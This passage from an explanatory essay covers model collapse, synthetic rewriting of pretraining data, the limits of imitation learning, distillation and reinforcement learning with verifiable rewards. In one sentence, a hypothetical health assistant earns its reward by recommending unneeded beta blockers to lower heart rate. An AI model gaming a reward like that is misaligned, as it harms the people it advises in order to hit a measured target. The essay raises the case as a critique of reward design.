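|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output | c × n | 100c |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 5.2c |
| The real data and all output so far | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.63c |

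If every batch is kept, the tenth makes up a tenth of the data. Its random errors shift the fitted model a tenth as far as they otherwise would, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. The sum in the last row never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

A model's output can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of faces, keeping the old images greatly slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in obvious ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The original TinyStories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the language experiment shows the value of keeping the original corpus, even when machines wrote it.

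*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This and the earlier results can both be true because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for the extra error that synthetic data causes compared with real data alone, even if that error never grows.

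Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about the same chart, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

For the web as a whole, the more realistic assumption is that text accumulates. People don't delete old pages when a new model comes out, and developers still have crawls from before ChatGPT. The assumption that new text replaces old is closer to the truth for recent subjects. A software library released this year has no older human text about it, so if models write most of the pages about it, the next model will learn about it mainly from those pages. The harm depends on whether the people who prompted the models gave them the documentation and corrected their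 mistakes.

### Tests with a shrinking share of human text

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) tested a case between these two assumptions. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added one new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100 per cent to about a sixth. This is harsher than the real web, where the old human text survives.

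Models tend to be more confident about text they wrote themselves than about other text, so during training the proposed remedy ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. The researchers tested recall by asking models to choose between true and false continuations of passages from the training text. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and they counted anything below 75 per cent as failure. On the batch of text that the models had rewritten at every stage, ordinary training failed between the first and second generations, while the new method lasted about three generations.

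The paper describes this as tolerating 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but the ratio actually compares the number of generations until failure, and the paper's conclusion gives 1.7 instead. Other results in the paper are less impressive. Across three tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and recall, the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text fell from 65.9 to 59.4 per cent with ordinary training and from 67.8 to 61.1 with the new method. The new method was ahead by about two points before any synthetic text was used, and it lost about as much afterwards as ordinary training did.

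In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's own confidence to filter its output. They prove that this can prevent collapse under their assumptions. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a result showing that biased selection can speed up collapse, and a model's confidence could well be biased towards common cases.

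According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), researchers believe that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. In the heights example, if one of the 100 people in each round is real and newly measured, the expected variance stops falling at about two-thirds of its original value. That preserves much of the spread, but one real person per round would do little to preserve very rare heights.

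Collapse also depends on where the synthetic text comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as that data traces back only to stable sources. A fixed model that rewrites human pages once is much closer to this case than to nine generations of copying.

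### Rewriting web pages on purpose

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method in which a model rewrites web pages in other styles, such as a Wikipedia article or a series of questions and answers. Models trained on a mixture of original and rewritten pages from C4 reached the same performance about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone. In 2025, the data company DatologyAI reported that training on its synthetic collection, BeyondWeb, was up to 7.7 times as fast as training on ordinary web text, but only 2.7 times as fast as training on another synthetic collection.

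Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 compares training on rewritten text with repeating the original. The researchers trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and then asked it short factual questions. It answered about 24 per cent correctly after ten epochs on the original text, 27 per cent after ten epochs on a single rewritten version, and 29 per cent after one epoch on each of ten rewritten versions. Most of the gain came from the single rewrite, which the model still saw ten times, so avoiding exact repetition was not the only benefit of rewriting.

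In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied how much rewritten text to use. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web text and three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from outlines. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text.

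At the larger data budgets, training on one-third machine-rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as training on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks was notably worse. In a finer search, the best share of text rewritten as clear prose was consistently about 30 per cent. The best share of text rewritten as questions and answers fell from about 50 per cent towards 30 as models and corpora grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in the smaller runs.

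The speed-up is large partly because the comparison was with unfiltered Common Crawl text. Rewriting spam as clear prose achieves some of what a quality filter does, and most developers already use one.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a more demanding baseline. They generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web pages. Their main experiments trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. Both halves came from a high-quality part of FineWeb, a public web collection. The table gives average scores on 12 tests, including those for two instructions taken from BeyondWeb.

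| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, high-quality part only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, a better web collection | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as summaries (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half written as continuations of the page (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
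| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

All these methods improved on the pages they started from, but simple paraphrasing did not beat DCLM, so a developer could have gained more by choosing better web pages. Maths problems, tables and questions beat DCLM, but the 12 tests include school maths problems and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from training on the tests' formats. The experiment doesn't show how good BeyondWeb itself is, because it used only two of BeyondWeb's instructions and a small model to carry them out.

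Niklaus and colleagues also report that the quality of the pages being rewritten matters little if the original text in the other half of the mixture is good. If that holds for much larger models, developers could rewrite some of the web text that their filters now discard and that forecasts of supply count as unusable.

It is uncertain whether this holds. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to larger models, synthetic text became less attractive and high shares of it did more harm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that leading developers obviously use synthetic data widely, but add that their own experiments don't show whether it can extend a corpus without hurting performance.

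### How can rewriting help if it adds no information?

The data processing inequality implies that rewriting a page can't add information about the world unless the rewriting model supplies some. But rewriting can make the page's information easier to use, as decrypting a message does.

Suppose a page states that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and another eight years later. A rewritten version contains the question "When did she win her second prize?" and the answer "1911". The original page implies this answer, but a model that trains on it may never do the sum, because predicting the next word doesn't require it. With the rewritten version, the model has to predict "1911", so it is trained directly on the answer.

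Finzi and colleagues, who ran the experiments with binary cells and chess games, proposed a measure called epiplexity for how much a learner with limited computation can learn from data. A corpus can be stored in two parts, a program that predicts the text within a fixed computing budget and a list of the corrections needed to recover the exact text from its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the two parts shortest in total. The corrections left by that program are whatever still looks random to a learner with that budget.

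Random digits have almost no epiplexity because they contain no pattern to store. A page that repeats one letter also has almost none, because a tiny program can produce it. Text with a lot of learnable structure has much more. For a neural network, a rough estimate is the sum, over all training tokens, of the loss at each token minus the final loss. A corpus that keeps lowering the loss for a long time gets a high score.

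A program that transforms data can increase the data's epiplexity by doing computation that the learner lacks the resources to do. This is a good explanation of why rewriting could help, but it is not direct evidence that rewriting web pages works for this reason, because the experiments used cellular automata and chess games, which follow exact rules.

Rewriting also loses some of what was in the original text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the original web pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. These losses may be why synthetic text works best when mixed with original pages, which still contain the rare words and details.

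### Where new information can come from

Synthetic text can contain more information than its source page if the model that wrote it adds information from its own training. The clearest example is the textbooks in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, where most of the facts and explanations came from the generating model. A small model can learn a lot this way. The models trained on TinyStories, for example, learned to write simple English from text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the information still comes from the stronger model's training data, and the small model may also learn the stronger model's mistakes. The developer of the strongest model also has no stronger model to generate training text.

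Larger generators mostly don't produce better training text, which suggests that rewriting doesn't work mainly by passing on such knowledge. In the main experiment by Niklaus and colleagues, a student model trained on maths problems written by a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 15.31, and one trained on problems written by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 14.76. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, the scores were 16.85 and 16.69. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter one brought no further gain.

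These comparisons suggest that much of the benefit comes from restating the source. They can't rule out that the generator's own knowledge also helped, because even the 1-billion-parameter Gemma had trained on far more than the 21 billion tokens used to train its student models.

A developer can also have a model write many answers and keep only those that pass a check. Running a program against a test suite, for example, can add information that was in neither the model nor its training text. Each pass or fail supplies at most one bit, but a model can make millions of attempts, and training on the successes makes similar answers more likely. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* lists checking or correcting synthetic data among the ways to prevent collapse.

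Machine-written text that has been checked can replace human text only if the check is reliable. Tests and proof checkers cover a good deal of programming and mathematics. No program can check whether a synthetic memoir accurately describes growing up in a particular village, so a developer still needs someone who grew up there to check it.

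## Can a model trained to imitate people outperform them?

A language model might outperform any one person it imitates, because it copies millions of people who together can know more than any of them does alone. But pretraining rewards the model for writing what people would have written, whether or not they were right, which suggests that it can at best equal them. In some ways it may do worse, since small errors can add up over a long task, and the model may copy an action without having the information that made it sensible.

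### How small errors add up

Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show the car in the middle of its lane. If the system drifts towards the kerb, it faces a situation that few recordings cover. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, which can take it further off course.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Say a task has T steps, each bad step costs 1, and the system has a probability ε of making an error at each step while it is still in situations the expert would have been in. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error. An error at the first step then costs T, an error at the next step costs T − 1, and so on, so:

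expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a model would spoil up to 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only one step. Doubling the length to 200 steps roughly quadruples the limit, to 20. If the average error rate is the same but most errors happen at the start, the number of spoiled steps can be about twice as high, which gives the general limit of ε × T², where ε is the average error rate and T is the number of steps.

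Language models face a similar problem, because each word they write becomes part of the text they continue. If a model makes a wrong step in a proof, it then has to predict what follows, and its training data has relatively few examples of people noticing a mistake halfway through a proof and going back.

Errors matter much less when they are easy to recover from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if a single wrong step adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra loss is at most u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here, though, ε is the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into, which recordings of the expert may not cover.

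In DAgger, their method for reducing that error rate, the system acts and the expert says what he would have done at each point. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, retrains the system and repeats the process. It worked better than earlier methods in a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The method requires an expert who can answer questions during training, and most people whose writing is in a web crawl aren't available to do that.

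*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that the quadratic growth can disappear even without an expert on hand. The result requires that:

- training uses the logarithmic penalty that language models use
- the system uses the same parameters at every step
- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

Under these conditions, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the task's total payoff is fixed, as in a win-or-lose game, the extra cost need not grow with T.

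The reason is easiest to see if every candidate system also does the same thing each time it faces the same situation. Suppose one candidate departs from the expert in 10 per cent of episodes. The chance that none of 50 recorded episodes reveals a departure is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, however many steps each episode has. Training therefore tends to rule out candidates that often depart from the expert. A candidate that departs in only a few episodes can lose no more than the payoff of those episodes. If each step had separate parameters, the number of candidates would multiply as tasks got longer, and the quadratic growth would return.

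In the paper's experiments on simulated walking and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between the imitator and the expert, which fits the theory. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

Language models use the logarithmic penalty and share parameters across steps, but people don't always continue the same text in the same way. The paper proves that error can still grow quadratically when experts vary in what they do, unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from. Compounding errors therefore make long tasks harder for an imitator, but they don't set a fixed limit on how long a task can be.

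### Copying an action without its reason

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A system then learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

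The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the system learns:

- probability of opening box 1 = 1/2
- probability of a prize after opening box 1 = 1
- probability of a prize after opening box 2 = 1

All three are correct for the expert. When the system plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, but half the time it finds the frog. Its own choice, unlike the expert's, isn't evidence of where the prize is. More records wouldn't help, because they would all show a prize.

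Something similar can happen with text. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and writes that the left lung shows signs of pneumonia. A model trained on the written reports can produce the same sentence without seeing an X-ray. It may then recommend a treatment, because in the reports that sentence always came from someone who had seen the X-ray.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which means not using them as evidence about hidden causes. The probability of a prize after the system opens box 1 is then:

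1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The system can still learn from what it finds. If box 1 contains the frog and the boxes stay as they are, it should open box 2 next time. But calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what caused what, and text often doesn't show which statements depended on something the writer saw. The problem goes away if the system can see everything relevant that the expert saw, so giving the radiology model the X-rays would help.

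*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can also make an imitator worse. In its example, a camera in a car films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so a system trained to imitate the driver learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives by itself, the light stays off until the system brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian.

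An experiment in a realistic driving game compared a system that was given the car's recent path with one that was not. The first predicted recorded human driving better, with a lower perplexity (0.834 compared with 0.989). But it also had more collisions, 6.5 on average compared with 3.4, though the numbers varied widely. Someone choosing between the two by held-out loss, the usual measure in pretraining, would have picked the system that collided more often.

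Researchers haven't found a solution that is both general and inexpensive. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more recent cases, including robots that learned to associate actions with a camera angle and ignored their instructions. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or repeated questions to an expert.

### Copying people's mistakes

An imitator with all the relevant information will still copy mistakes that many people make. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if models learn misconceptions from text and larger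 models learn them better.

Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger. OpenAI later improved GPT-3's TruthfulQA score a lot by fine-tuning it with human feedback and example answers. In January 2025, the benchmark's creators released a version in which a model chooses between one true answer and one false one. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, which announced this version, judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance.

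It is hard to tell how much of this progress is real, because the answer options in the multiple-choice versions contain clues to which ones are true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier, trained on six features of the answers such as their length and the number of negative words, could tell true answers from false ones 68.9 per cent of the time without the questions.

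Negative words were the biggest clue. For example, "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones, because the truth about many superstitions is that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model reached 83 per cent from the answers alone. When they removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of 790, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52 per cent, close to guessing.

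The results from 2021 are still good evidence that a model can learn popular misconceptions from imitation alone. High scores on the multiple-choice versions are much weaker evidence of how truthful current chatbots are.

### Many people's mistakes can cancel out

Imitation works better when people make different mistakes. Suppose five people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

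- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- All five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

These add up to 68 per cent, and with 25 people the majority would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But if all five had copied their answer from the same website, voting would gain nothing. When a misconception is popular, voting makes the wrong answer more likely. If each person had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of five would be right just 32 per cent of the time.

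A language model can take something like a vote. If 60 per cent of writers give the right answer, a well-trained model gives it a probability of about 0.6. A setting called the temperature then affects what the model writes, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of writing the 60 per cent answer |
|---|---|
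| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is right as often as a writer picked at random. Near zero, it almost always gives the most common answer.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model which perfectly learns a mixture of experts can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1 if they all contribute equally on every question, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it can beat them all. A model trained on one expert can also beat that expert at a low temperature if the expert's only mistakes are random slips, because the right answer is still the one the expert gives most often.

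They tested this on chess, using games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the moves as text, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

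With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, so a vote among them removes fewer individual mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but random blunders alone don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The experiment didn't vary the diversity of moves separately from skill, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

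Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Avoiding a blunder at a critical moment can decide a game. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

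### Combining what different people know

Voting is one of several ways a model can outperform every contributor. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each by having simulated experts write about the same invented people and places, then training a language model on the resulting text.

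Skill denoising is the voting effect. When each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. Voting can work even when most experts are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. If 20 people name the right city and the other 80 name 40 different cities, the right one can still get the most votes by a wide margin.

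Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a plumber are each right 90 per cent of the time about their own trade and 50 per cent of the time about the other's. Each averages 70 per cent across both subjects. If the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the text about law, and the plumber writes nine-tenths of the text about plumbing, a model that copies the text is right 86 per cent of the time on either subject:

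0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

A model can outperform the people it imitates even at a temperature of 1. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. People on the web often write confidently about subjects they know little about, so the gain may be smaller there.

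Skill generalization means answering a question that no contributor to the training data could answer. For example, one person may know who designed a bridge, and another may know where that engineer was born. A model that has learned both facts could work out where the bridge's designer was born, even if nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of combining two facts that the same expert knew. They then asked it to combine two facts when no single expert knew both.

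The model got 34 per cent of these questions right, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which names often appear together. Its score rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the engineer's name, which split a question that nobody could answer into two simpler ones that people could.

People have made discoveries by connecting published findings. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, and that others linked the opposite changes to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Researchers on the two subjects seldom cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A model trained on both sets of papers has the information needed to suggest the same treatment,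 but it still has to make the connection, and someone has to test the idea in a trial.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers also train models to imitate other models, which they call distillation. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested the popular practice of fine-tuning weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up much of ChatGPT's style, and people who compared the results were impressed. But the models picked up little of its knowledge, and tests of particular abilities showed little improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

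The game with the frog suggests that when ChatGPT knows a fact and the smaller model doesn't, copying ChatGPT's answer may teach the smaller model to sound confident about things it doesn't know. Copying a single teacher also removes the main advantage of copying a crowd, because the student has no other source to correct the teacher's consistent mistakes, though it may still avoid some of the random ones.

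Distillation has since proved more useful than those early results suggested, particularly when the teacher model writes out its reasoning. Dong and colleagues, for example, started with a model that had learned how to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report from Microsoft AI, describes a model that the company chose to train without distillation from other companies' models. Its main pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens from human sources, and the developers tried to remove any AI-written text from them. The developers also began reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of reasoning.

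Microsoft AI says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It accepts that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities, but argues that abilities acquired this way lack the steerability and robustness needed to keep improving through long reinforcement learning runs. Its model, trained without distillation, scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. These scores show that a developer can build a strong model without copying another company's, but finding out whether distillation would have made it worse would require a comparison with a distilled model trained in otherwise the same way.

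### Where imitation stops helping

A model trained only to imitate people can be more accurate than any of them if they make different mistakes, and it can answer questions on more subjects than any one person can. It can also draw conclusions from facts that nobody has put together. Even where it is no better than a competent person, it may work much faster, and a developer can run thousands of copies.

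Training a model to imitate people is unlikely to correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, unless the training text also contains evidence against the mistake and the model uses it. Imitation can't supply an observation that nobody recorded and that can't be inferred from what they did record. It also doesn't reliably produce skills beyond those people show in the text, even when the model would need such skills to predict well what people write.

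Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery outside their framework. The chess models, for example, improved on weak players by making fewer of those players' mistakes, not by discovering new strategies. They would have assigned a low probability to a strategy that none of the players had ever tried, and lowering the temperature makes unlikely moves even rarer.

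## What can a model learn from trial and feedback that the corpus does not contain?

An imitator learns what people did, while a system that tries things and sees the results can also learn what works. A clean comparison comes from the board game Go. For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned from records of amateur games, while the other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

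| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-play network was worse at predicting human moves than a network trained on human games, but it was beating that network within a day of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

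In each position, AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses these suggestions to simulate 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual result, which makes the next search better. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to favour variations that nobody had known.

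Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce some feedback.

### The argument for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI in general should move from human examples to experience. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use most of the human data that can still improve a strong system. New theorems and discoveries aren't in that data. Any fixed method of generating synthetic data would also stop being useful as the system improved, whereas the experience a system learns from becomes more advanced as the system gets stronger.

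Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They also object to having people score answers in advance, because a system can't learn a strategy that its judges underrate. They would rather score answers by their consequences, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. A system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed contact with the world to learn otherwise.

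Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience has some weak points. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulations but not open-ended problems. They think that systems able to act on computers and reason in language can now handle such problems. But those systems got their breadth from human text, and AlphaProof began with human proofs, so the examples show experience adding to human data more than replacing it. Some discoveries can also be made from existing text, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

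Measured consequences can be bad targets too. A health assistant rewarded for lowering resting heart rate could earn that reward by recommending beta blockers to people who don't need them. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward. This brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to avoid, although users would be judging results rather than predictions.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

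Developers already train language models on a simple kind of experience. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model repeatedly attempts a problem, such as finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, and an automatic check scores each attempt.

1. The model writes 16 answers, each with as much working as it likes. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities. Many attempts divide by small primes and make a slip. One uses the fact that 93² is 8,649, which is 16 too many, so 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4).
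2. A short program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Say four of the 16 are right.
3. Each attempt gets a score relative to the group: (reward − average reward) / standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right attempts score 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and the tokens in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these scores. Then it moves on to other questions.

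The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound method, and training also reinforces any pointless steps in a correct attempt. Over thousands of questions, though, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, so the model can learn them without anyone having to point them out.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, straight from a base model and without example solutions. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Newer models get nearly all such questions right. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its work.

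### How little a pass or fail conveys

A pass or fail conveys a full bit only when the two are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p:

average information per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At R1-Zero's initial success rate on AIME, this is 0.62 bits. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it is 0.011 bits.

R1-Zero made 10,400 × 512, or about 5.3 million, attempts during training. The correctness rewards therefore conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at roughly 3 bits per token after good compression is about 44 trillion bits, or eight million times as much.

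However, counting bits of feedback can mislead. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, through 4.9 million games whose results contained at most 4.9 million bits. Perfect play follows from the rules, so self-play mainly supplied the computation needed to work out good moves. Practising factorisation can help a model in the same way. But nobody can deduce the result of a drug trial from the corpus, so each result adds information about the world.

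A few million bits of feedback can improve a model a lot only if it already succeeds sometimes. An untrained model picking from a list of 200,000 tokens would write a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10^26 attempts. All 16 attempts would be wrong, so every score in step 3 would be zero and the model would learn nothing. DeepSeek's base model could produce plausible solutions because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so some of R1-Zero's reasoning may have come from them.

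A pretrained model has the same trouble with any question that is too hard for it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the questions a model most needs to learn from are the ones on which every attempt tends to fail.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training only reinforces what a model sometimes does already, it might add nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

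Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked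 solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Guessing could inflate the base models' scores. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school word problems, 24 out of 25 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning, as did five out of six on AIME. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

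*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model prolonged training on a wide range of tasks. The model's results improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These are large gains, but they don't show whether the original model could have solved the same puzzles in a few hundred attempts.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. In another experiment, training seemed to level off, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even when right answers in the wrong format counted as correct. The paper describes this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

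The best evidence that a model can learn something new from trial and feedback comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything in the pretraining text. They made up rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and trained a small model from scratch on chains of single steps. They then gave it strings to reduce to one letter and rewarded it only for the right final letter. The harder strings needed more steps than would fit in the space allowed.

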